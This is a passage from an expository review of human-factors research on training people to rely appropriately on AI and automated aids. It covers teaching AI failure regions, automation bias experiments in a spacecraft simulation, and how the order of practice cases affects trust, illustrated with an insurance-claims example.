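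One region contained highways at night without cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather, but not the absence of cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. The search then found an image outside the region that also matched the description, a city street at night with many cars, and a later version specified an uncongested highway. In a separate test on pictures containing apples, the method produced "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them. A human trainer can use the same technique without software. If her draft rule is "the model fails on complicated claims", she can look for complicated claims it handled well and simple ones it got wrong, and revise the rule until it excludes the first group and includes the second.

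#### A gain on one task and none on another

Each region became a lesson. Trainees tried a case, learned the result, and then saw the region's description, the accuracy of people and AI there, and more examples. The researchers tested the lessons on the traffic-light images, with four groups of 50 people judging 20 images at a time, and on multiple-choice exam questions. People answered 15 exam questions at a time and saw answers and one-sentence explanations from the language model GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw live recommendations during the test about whether to use the AI on each case.

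| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After the region lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After the lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Practice on another method's regions, without descriptions | 80.4% | not tested |

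On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). This was the only statistically significant improvement over that condition in the table. People also took 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. On exam questions, the lessons made no difference.

Live recommendations did not help. On traffic lights, they led trained people to choose the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, up from 25.5%, but accuracy was lower than with the lessons alone. On exam questions, people who received only recommendations scored about five points lower than those with no guidance and took six seconds longer per question. The researchers describe this harm as weakly significant, and the p-value after correction is 0.10. The result is still a reason not to assume that a correct rule becomes more useful when the interface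 repeats it on every case.

The traffic-light result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the choice of regions produced the gain. The group that practised on another method's regions scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance. That group also wasn't given the descriptions, so even a real difference could have come from the descriptions rather than the regions.

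The descriptions themselves are another reason for doubt. One of the ten reads "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most photographs taken from a car. Seven mention traffic lights, but the trainees were trying to detect traffic lights, so they couldn't use the presence of one to decide whether to trust the AI. People probably didn't learn ten distinct rules from these lessons. They may have learned from the examples and feedback, or just become more willing to use an AI they had been neglecting, since the share of images on which they chose its answer rose from 16.5% to 25.5%.

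The algorithm also did poorly at recovering regions that the researchers had planted in simulated data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match scored 0.02 for road scenes, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Some planted regions overlapped, which may partly explain the low scores. Designers should therefore treat the algorithm's regions as suggestions and check each against new cases before teaching it to overseers.

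Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had no effect on exam questions because the gap in performance between people and the AI was wide, and because GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which alerted people to possible errors without any lesson. Another possible reason is that everyone, including the untaught group, first read a card giving the AI's accuracy by subject (85% on management and marketing, for example, and 42% on global facts). Most of the regions found by the algorithm were also subjects, such as marketing, psychology and global statistics, so the lessons may have repeated what people had just read. If the regions already have familiar names, a short table of accuracies might provide much of the lessons' benefit.

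An overseer has to be able to recognise any region a designer teaches from what she can see before she knows the right answer. For example, a reviewer can recognise "injury claims" because the type of claim is printed on the form. "Claims in which the doctor's report contradicts the draft" would not work as a region, because she would have to open the file to identify them, and she needs help deciding whether to open it.

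A designer who lacks the data for these methods can still pick cases by hand. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandrasekaran and others in which seven hand-picked examples made crowd workers better at recognising when a system that answers questions about pictures would fail.

### Tutorials that contained no failures

A method for selecting cases doesn't help if it selects for the wrong thing. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) built tutorials to teach people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which their model was 86% accurate. They compared several ways of choosing ten practice reviews, including random selection.

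In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews without help from the model. Eighty had no training. The others each received one of five kinds of training: a list of guidelines, ten random reviews, ten reviews chosen to cover the words most important to the model, ten chosen to repeat those words at intervals, or ten chosen to repeat them plus the guidelines. After each practice review, people saw the right answer and the model's prediction, with the words that led to it highlighted.

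All the trained groups reached about 60%. Only the groups given the guidelines or the random reviews did significantly better than the untrained group, and the tutorials did not differ significantly from one another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that selected reviews would beat random ones, but the results did not support this.

This result seems to count against the view that random cases teach poorly, but the tutorials taught people how to recognise fake reviews, using patterns the model had found. They could not teach where the model fails, because it had classified all the practice reviews correctly. Those reviews came from its training data, on which it performed better than on new reviews. If an insurer took practice claims from its model's training data, its reviewers could likewise see an AI that almost never errs. Practice cases should come from data the model was not trained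 on.

In the next experiment, another 480 people received the combined tutorial and then varying amounts of help from the model. Highlighting words in colours that showed whether they pointed to a genuine or a fake review raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the model's verdict, the guidelines and a statement of the model's 86% accuracy did not significantly improve on the coloured highlights. In a third experiment, training with tutorials did improve accuracy with each of three ways of highlighting words.

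After the tutorials, people were still far less accurate than the model whose verdicts they saw. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right on about 86% of reviews. Someone who was right on only 70% must have rejected correct verdicts on at least 16 of every 100 reviews, and more if they also caught some wrong ones. Lai and colleagues conclude that the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in the model's predictions. Telling people how accurate the model was did not significantly raise their trust either.

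Participants seemed unaware of the problem. About 90% of those who had the combined tutorial in the first experiment called it useful, a higher share than for any other tutorial, though they were no more accurate than participants who had the others. Interviews in an earlier pilot suggest that they had memorised words instead. Seven of the 12 people in the pilot who studied selected examples relied on memorised words, and one remarked that "Chicago is deceptive". Naming the city was a sign of a fake review in these data because all the hotels were in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to mention the city instead of specific places. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, Chicago might be a specific point of comparison. A trainee who remembers only the word can't tell when the rule stops working, which is a reason to give her a second practice case in which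 the same feature calls for the opposite action.

### When the AI's failures do not look alike

All these methods assume that when two cases look similar to a person, the AI will get both right or both wrong. That may hold for a detector that misses distant traffic lights. The assumption is much less reliable for a language model, which handles many different tasks and can fail on a question that looks easier than one it has just answered correctly.

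Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

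For most randomly paired questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, so Vafa and colleagues had to train a program to find pairs for which they would. Not changing it was often sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But a designer who picks cases at random from everything a language model can do will mostly pick ones that don't change what people expect on other tasks.

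Using a statistical model fitted to the responses, the researchers estimated that a wrong answer would change people's expectations on 46% of random pairs, and a right answer on 32%. Difficulty seemed to matter too. In one example, people who saw a right answer to a basic question about colour were unlikely to change their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but those who saw a wrong answer were more likely to. They appeared to reason that anything that fails an easy question will fail a hard one.

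This rule does not reliably hold for language models. Llama-2, a model from 2023, solved an economics problem and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identically worded version. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, then failed to identify which of two short scenarios described a clearly wrong act. In all three cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right. Current models are far more capable and no longer make these particular mistakes. The way people generalised will probably outlast the mistakes, though Vafa and colleagues expect that it may also change as people come to know the models better.

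A more capable model can produce worse results if its abilities are harder to predict. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She judges the first model correctly, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. She sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a third of the answers she accepts from it are wrong.

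They looked for this effect in eight real models by combining each model's answers with estimates of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever she thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who required 99% confidence. Scores in the second comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from a statistical model instead of people working with each AI. This is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows why a designer can't use an overall accuracy score to determine which cases trainees will misjudge.

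For a language model, the most useful practice cases may be those from which people generalise wrongly. A designer could collect pairs in which the AI gets one case right and fails on another that looks similar or easier, ask a few reviewers to predict the second result from the first, and keep the pairs that most of them get wrong. Software could help find such pairs, because Vafa and colleagues' statistical model was fairly good at predicting whether a pair would change someone's mind. No experiment described here has tested whether training with such pairs leads people to rely on the AI more appropriately.

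#### Lessons carry over from one task to the next

Teaching people well about one region can also disturb what they expect in another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the original results of the experiment that *The Belief Update Gate* later reanalysed. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of image questions, and varied the order of the three tasks.

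People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If one person's estimate was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who finished the image questions with an estimate of 90% would start on grammar about 18 points higher than someone who finished their previous task at 30%.

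Some of this could reflect personality, since a generally optimistic person will give high estimates throughout. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next one when the researchers left people's stated beliefs out of the calculation. Personality can't easily explain that, because the researchers had varied the order of the tasks. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict. All three tasks used the same AI, so poor grammar may be a fair reason to be a little more careful about its travel plans. But the carry-over does harm when the AI's reliability varies as much between tasks as it did here.

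People were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was more accurate. An accuracy estimate 10 points higher on one trial raised the odds of delegating on the next by nearly a fifth. Among people with equal beliefs about the AI, those who felt more confident in their own ability delegated less.

If the insurer's model also drafts customer letters almost perfectly, practicing on letters may make reviewers trust it too much on injury claims. Each task needs its own practice cases, even if the designer thinks the AI's weaknesses on it are obvious. Asking trainees to estimate the AI's accuracy just before the first case of each new task would show how much trust they carried over from the previous task, and which tasks need more cases to correct it.

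## Letting trainees experience AI failures

A designer who knows where an AI system fails can tell trainees about the failures or let them experience a few. Telling them takes one sentence and doesn't expose anyone to wrong output. But the students in Skitka's study had been told in their instructions that the aid could miss events and give wrong directives, and they still followed 65% of the wrong directives. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments on whether people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail than after only hearing that it can.

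### The simulated spacecraft

The Berlin experiments used versions of AutoCAMS, a simulation in which the participant looks after a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within a target range until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, displays a diagnosis and recommends a repair.

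Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent changes, which together show what is really wrong. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the software records which readings each participant looked at. The researchers scored verification as the share of the relevant readings that a participant opened. Participants must fit this checking around two other tasks, recording one reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random times.

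In terms of the insurance example, the aid's diagnosis is like a drafted decision, with the readings as the claim file, while its alarm is more like a model that flags suspicious claims. Overlooking a fault that set off no alarm is an omission error, and ordering a repair based on a wrong diagnosis is a commission error. Inexperience with the task can't easily explain either error, since participants practised diagnosing faults by hand in a session of about four hours before they first used the aid.

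### Training in which the alarm stayed silent

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The experimenters warned all participants that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Everyone then trained on ten faults. The aid missed two of them for one group but detected all ten for the other, whose members knew only from the warning that it could fail. After every 20 minutes of training, the experimenter gave feedback based on participants' records of the faults they had found, so that nobody could overlook the two misses.

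The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, stayed silent on the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked fault 10 (no alarm) | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked fault 13 (no alarm) | 22.2% | 18.2% |
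| Followed the wrong diagnosis of fault 14 | 74% across both groups | 74% across both groups |

Seeing two misses in training made a large difference at fault 10. The groups were tiny (the percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). People who had seen the aid miss faults also opened about a third more readings per minute while it reported nothing wrong. This fits the result, because checking readings is how someone would find a fault the alarm had missed.

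By fault 13 the gap had closed. The people who started with only a warning had by then experienced one real miss, which apparently taught them about as much as two practice misses had taught the others. On this evidence, the training prevented people's first omission error but did little else.

The value of a practice failure depends on how much harm the first error does and whether the overseer ever finds out about it. In the simulator, an undetected fault pushes cabin conditions out of range, so participants probably noticed eventually that the aid had failed. An insurance reviewer who approves a wrong draft may never learn of the mistake and could repeat it for months. A practice failure should therefore help her more than it helped the participants in this experiment.

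The training had no effect on commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the two groups. Both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to the diagnosis on the earlier faults. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How thoroughly participants checked the aid when it was right therefore helped predict whether they would catch its mistake.

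### Trainees learn about the failure they saw

The same laboratory had already run the reverse experiment, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, participants who saw the wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that the aid could fail. But they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

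Bahner and colleagues treat this specificity, in Lee and See's sense, as a sound basis for trust. The participants' reasoning also seems defensible, because every diagnosis in training had been correct and the general warning was their only evidence against the diagnoses. The problem was that the practice cases left out a kind of failure the test contained. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each automated function and the ways it can fail.

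Distrust does sometimes spread from one function to another. Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which it did, and Biswas and colleagues found that estimates of an AI's accuracy partly carried over between tasks. In the Berlin experiments, however, such spillover did not reach the behaviour that catches errors.

A later experiment with a similar simulation and a longer delay before the test suggests the same. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses, or prone to missing faults. A week later, they took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the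 test.

For a language model, the equivalent distinction may be between two kinds of error in a single output. A summary of a claim file can state something false or leave out something important. A trainee who has only seen a false statement may learn to check each sentence of the summary against the file. That catches invented facts, but she could do it perfectly and still not notice that the summary omits an earlier claim for the same injury. To find omissions, she would have to read the file and look for important facts missing from the summary. The Berlin results suggest she will probably not do this until she has practiced on a summary with an omission.

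If time allows only one kind of failure, wrong advice seems a better choice than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had 45 people work through several trials with an aid that performed perfectly, then gave either wrong advice or none. Both failures made people's diagnoses slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People also made many more errors from automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. One likely reason is that people without advice have to make the diagnosis themselves, whereas wrong advice looks just like right advice and they can simply accept it.

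That ranking depends on whether people can notice missing advice. A reviewer will notice if the model produces no draft, but not if it fails to flag a fraudulent claim, because that claim looks like any other in the queue. Four in five of the people who had received only a warning missed the first fault that didn't set off an alarm, so a designer whose system filters or flags cases can't treat omissions as the milder problem.

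### One wrong diagnosis at the start

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment on training with wrong diagnoses from an automated aid, with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. The students used the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that participants had to pass a 45-minute skills test in preparation. The experimenters also told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

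Two of the groups got a wrong diagnosis from the aid on the first fault. Anyone who accepted it would have found out, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The aid then gave correct diagnoses for either 5 or 20 faults in a row, followed by a wrong one. The other two groups had the same sequences without the initial failure.

| People who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
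|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, one early failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Manzey and colleagues report that the difference was significant (p < 0.03), but it is based on only 11 errors. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value just under 0.05 for the same data.

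Nearly all of the difference comes from the groups that had seen 5 correct diagnoses. After 20, three people without an early failure made the error, compared with two people with one. The protection may wear off as correct diagnoses accumulate, or the result may be chance, since one or two people could change it in groups of 22. Among those with no earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, perhaps because they had practiced checking four times as much. The table therefore does not support the idea that a long run of success made people careless.

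#### Trust recovered, but checking stayed high

Manzey and colleagues tracked trust and checking in the longer groups, which worked four half-hour blocks. Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The early failure sharply reduced trust, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Trust then climbed slowly but did not reach the level of the group without an early failure. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to offset one wrong one.

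For a designer, this is an attractive result because people who had seen the early failure regained their trust in a good system but kept the habit of checking it. Throughout the session, they opened 97.4% of the readings necessary to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, so they skipped about one necessary reading in 38 instead of one in 12. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took over their checks.

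Manzey and colleagues suggest that persistent checking reduced the risk of a commission error, but they compared checking in the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, where the early failure made almost no difference to errors. The large difference in errors was in the groups with shorter runs of correct diagnoses. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that one failure changes how much people check over two hours, but much weaker evidence that the change in checking still prevents errors by the end. If the protection fades, overseers would need occasional failures during work as well as in training.

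This is also not evidence for putting failures early, because the experiment tested the selection of cases, not their order. The groups with an early failure saw two failures in all, and the others saw one.

More checking counted as success in this experiment because participants were told to check every diagnosis. The insurance reviewers should leave most car-repair files closed, so checking more files overall would waste much of their time. The experiment doesn't show whether a practice failure makes people better at choosing what to check. A failure in a recognisable type of case, shown alongside similar cases that the AI handles well, is more likely to help with this than a failure with no visible pattern.

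### Opening the evidence without taking it in

Some people follow wrong advice even after opening all the information that contradicts it. In another experiment in the same paper, Manzey and colleagues had 42 people work with one of three versions of the aid and 14 work without one. None of the aided participants saw a failure before the test, though all had received a warning. They opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to recognize the error. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

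People who caught the error spent longer than usual on the readings that did not fit the aid's diagnosis. Those who followed the aid spent the same time per reading as they had when its diagnoses were correct. They seem to have looked at the readings without comparing them with what the aid had told them, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

The 88-person experiment tested this more directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and a questionnaire asked which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Of the 11 people who made the commission error, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it had been much lower. Only one person knew about the contradiction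 and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

Those three people reported a standard nitrogen flow, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have seen what they expected, or they may have seen the true value and misremembered it after deciding. The questionnaire can't rule out the second explanation because it was given after the decision. The timing data from the other experiment favour inattention, but four people are too few to settle the matter.

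Telling trainees to open the file, or recording that they opened it, does not ensure that they read it. A designer could ask trainees, before they approve a draft, to write down the one fact in the file that supports or contradicts it. A practice failure also teaches more if the trainee can catch it only by reading the file. If the insurance model recommends paying for a back injury and the hospital report describes a broken wrist, a trainee who opens the report and still approves the draft learns about her own checking as well as about the model.

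### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. This seems to rule out training with failures, although Manzey also worked on all the Berlin experiments.

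The experiments support the review on instructions. Among participants who received only a warning, 80% overlooked the first silent fault, and 43% followed a wrong diagnosis in the 42-person comparison, as did 20% in the 88-person one. A warning alone therefore left many errors, but the figures don't show that warnings are useless, because every participant received one.

Whether these experiments contradict the review's claim about training depends on what "prevented" means. If it means "eliminated", the results are consistent with the claim. Two people who had already seen the aid fail followed its next wrong diagnosis, and two of the 11 who had trained with silent alarms overlooked each silent fault in the test. If it means that no training reduces the errors, the drop in omission errors from 80% to 18.2% is evidence against the claim, and the drop in commission errors from 20.4% to 4.5%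 is weaker evidence against it. Manzey and colleagues evidently read the review as saying only that training cannot eliminate the errors, since they cite it when they suggest that training should include experience of failures.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute the bias largely to attention, which also suggests a limit to what training can do. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Experiencing a failure in practice can persuade a trainee that checking matters, but it can't give her more attention. If her queue leaves two minutes per check and each check takes four, she will have to skip some, however well she remembers the failure.

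### How many failures to show

One or two failures were enough to change behaviour in these experiments. Two silent alarms in training had this effect, and one during the test had a similar effect on the group that had only been warned. After one wrong diagnosis, participants checked more for two hours. None of the Berlin experiments compared a few failures with many, so we can't tell from them whether a fifth or a tenth would add anything. They suggest that one or two failures of each kind will convince trainees that such failures happen. Trainees need more examples to learn to recognise where they happen, because they can't tell from one case which of its features matter.

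When a system is reliable, including even a few failures makes the practice set unrepresentative. Suppose the insurer's model errs on 2% of drafts for storm-damage claims. Ten random drafts would contain no errors 82% of the time, so the designer builds a set with three wrong drafts and seven right ones. A trainee who starts with no opinion of the model and assumes the set is representative will use the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule to estimate an 8/12, or 67%, chance that the next draft is right, when the true chance is 98%.

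What such a set can still teach accurately is what wrong drafts look like. Suppose 60% of the wrong drafts contain no repair estimate, compared with 5% of the right ones. A missing estimate is then 12 times as common among wrong drafts, and it multiplies the odds of an error by 12, whatever those odds were to begin with. In the practice set the odds start at 30 to 70, and at work they start at 2 to 98. The same sign therefore implies very different chances of an error:

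| Chance that the draft is wrong | Practice set, 30% errors | Real work, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No repair estimate in the draft | 84% | 20% |
| Repair estimate in the draft | 15% | 0.9% |

Using the earlier figures (4 minutes for a check that finds 80% of errors, and 50 minutes lost for each error accepted), opening the file saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. A trainee who assumes the error rates from practice apply to her work will open every file. Checks and uncaught errors will then take about 420 minutes per 100 claims. The training would have left her worse off than checking nothing, which would lose only 100 minutes to errors. If she knows the true rate, she will open the file only when the estimate is missing, on about six claims in 100, and the total will be about 76 minutes.

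The designer should tell trainees that the practice set contains far more errors than they will meet at work, and give them the real rate for each region. The designer should not rely on the number alone, because a stated accuracy did little for Lai and colleagues' participants, and few trainees will recalculate the odds for themselves. With a direct rule, such as "open the file when the draft has no repair estimate", they don't have to. The designer can also check whether the correction has worked by asking trainees, after the practice set, how many errors they expect in their next 100 drafts.

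This assumes that the designer randomly draws the wrong drafts from the model's real errors and the right ones from its correct drafts. Picking the most striking errors distorts the signs of error that trainees learn, as well as the rate. If the three wrong drafts in the practice set all lack an estimate, trainees may conclude that a draft with an estimate is safe, even though 40% of the real errors have one.

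The Berlin experiments avoided this problem because failures were common in both training and testing. The alarm missed two of ten faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so people who expected frequent misses were right. An overseer who has just seen several failures and then works with a system that errs on one draft in 50 may expect too many errors, and these experiments don't show how quickly her expectations would adjust.

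## Putting the cases in order

A designer who has chosen twenty practice cases, four of them failures, can place those failures in 4,845 different ways. Researchers have compared only a few of these arrangements, mostly ones that group the failures at the start or at the end. Some experiments suggest that early failures damage trust most, and others that late ones do. Much of this conflict comes from differences in when the experiments measured trust.

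### Kitchen rules in two orders

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which students checked whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They had thirty cooking videos and an AI tool that searched them for a given action, object and place, then sorted them into matches and non-matches. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and another four involved things it often misidentified or missed, such as pineapple. One group started with the rules that showed the tool's strengths and the other with those that showed its weaknesses. Half of each group also saw explanations of why the tool had matched a video.

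Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the rules. Order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.058), which corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between the groups. The explanations made no significant difference to errors.

Starting with the weaknesses also had a drawback. Students who did so later underestimated how accurately the tool recognised the items it was good at, and they were less confident in these estimates. A recency effect would have raised their estimates, because they had worked with the tool's strengths last. On the items it recognised badly, the two groups did not differ significantly.

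Neither order taught the students to predict what the tool would do. Each student guessed whether the tool would count each of twelve stills from the videos as a match for a search. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, where chance would give 50%, and order made no significant difference. The explanations did make students more confident in their predictions. One order led to more errors and the other to a lower opinion of the tool's strengths, but neither produced calibration, because the students could barely tell where the tool would succeed.

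The result on errors is further limited as a guide to onboarding because Nourani and colleagues counted errors during the sequence itself and did not run a separate test afterward. Students who started with the tool's strengths reached the difficult rules after it had worked well for them four times, while the others reached those rules without that experience. People may be more careful with a system they don't know yet. If so, an insurer that put failures first would see its trainees catch more of them in training, but would not learn how many they'd catch a month later.

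The students also chose their own searches, so the two groups worked through the same rules but may have seen different outputs. Among students who had explanations, those who saw the weaknesses first reported using the explanations less. The order may therefore have changed what evidence students looked at as well as how they weighed it.

In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (2024), Nourani, Hashky and Ragan repeated the task and analyzed results from 376 people, all of whom saw explanations. People who started with the strengths again made more errors, and they also worked faster. But the effect on errors was much smaller. The reported statistics imply that order accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in errors, or a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This time, order alone had no significant effect on how people rated the tool's strengths. Two experiments therefore support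 the claim that starting with strengths leads to more errors during the task, but only the smaller one supports the claim that starting with weaknesses makes people underrate the system.

### Experts, novices and sceptics

An early failure can spoil a first impression only if the user notices it. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and spiders with labels from a simulated classifier, 19 of them right and 21 wrong. People saw either all the right labels first or all the wrong ones first, and had to judge for themselves whether each was correct. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year. The rest knew little or nothing about it.

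Participants rated their trust in the classifier after every five photographs. The order of right and wrong labels made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier either way and overestimated its accuracy, but it mattered a great deal to the experts. Experts who saw the wrong labels first trusted the classifier less on average, and their trust hardly rose when it then got 19 labels right in a row. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as they saw errors.

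Their comments show the same asymmetry. Of the 28 experts who saw the right labels first, 21 described their trust falling. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only eight described a slight rise, while 11 said they had distrusted the classifier regardless. One noticed that it had improved but could not trust it again because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

This classifier was wrong more often than it was right, so experts who never came to trust it were not making much of a mistake, and their distrust is weak evidence that experts should see a system's successes first. The insurer worries that a veteran claims adjuster will dismiss a much more reliable model, one that is right on 95% of claims, because she saw three bad drafts on her first morning. We can't estimate how likely that is from an experiment with such an unreliable classifier.

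Order could still matter to beginners, despite the novices' results. Nourani and colleagues point out that novices might respond as the experts did if they could recognise the errors. Showing them the right answer after each practice case would make this possible. On this evidence, a new hire needs more feedback than a veteran, but there is little reason to order her cases differently.

#### Sorting trainees by attitude

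People also arrive with opinions about AI. Before the 2024 kitchen task, participants answered 98 questions about their knowledge of AI, their hopes and fears about it, and their personality. An algorithm then sorted them into two groups. One tended to be more anxious and negative about AI, and the other more accepting of it and better informed.

These profiles seemed to change how order affected people's ratings of the tool's strengths (p < 0.05 for the interaction), but not how it affected task errors. Among people who saw the strengths first, the sceptics underrated them more than the optimists did, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Nourani and colleagues suggest that a good first impression may not be enough for sceptics, who may need a more personal approach. The evidence is too weak to justify choosing the order of cases based on a person's attitude.

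Sorting reviewers this way also raises an ethical problem, because an employer would be collecting scores for anxiety and neuroticism from its own staff. Nourani and colleagues warn that profiling can produce stereotypes and threaten privacy. They call for informed consent and anonymised data used for no other purpose. It would be less intrusive to watch what a trainee does in her first few practice cases. If she rejects good drafts, the designer can bring forward cases the model handles well, and if she approves everything, cases it gets wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this approach, but it starts from the behaviour the designer wants to change.

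### A good session at the start or at the end

The experiments described so far each took place in a single sitting. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, each two days apart. People did two searches per session. In each search, they looked for the one home out of twelve that met a client's requirements and earned a bonus for finding it. They could ask an AI for a suggestion, then open the listing and check it. Within a session, the AI's advice was either always right or always wrong, which gave eight possible patterns over the three sessions, with 24 to 26 people in each.

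Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every session, and the researchers compared each group's average across the three sessions. With only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last (p = 0.013). When it came in the middle, average trust did not differ significantly from either. With two good sessions, order made no significant difference. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the group whose only good session came first and the group that had one bad session followed by two good ones. The researchers take this as a sign of how much first impressions matter, but with groups this small, trust in the two groups could still have differed.

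For a trainee about to begin real work, trust at the end of onboarding matters more than average trust during it, and the two can differ. In this experiment, participants whose good session came first gave their first rating while they were still pleased with the AI. Because trust tended to change slowly, their average could stay fairly high even as their trust declined. Participants whose good session came last had already given two low ratings before the AI improved, so only their third could reflect the improvement.

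People's behavior in the final session gives a better idea of where they ended up. Each cell below shows the figures for that session's first and second searches.

| Advice in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | Asked for the AI's suggestion | Accepted it, of those who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 73%, 69% | 84%, 89% |
| Right, wrong, right | 58%, 58% | 71%, 93% |
| Wrong, right, right | 65%, 69% | 53%, 72% |
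| Wrong, wrong, right | 63%, 63% | 67%, 73% |
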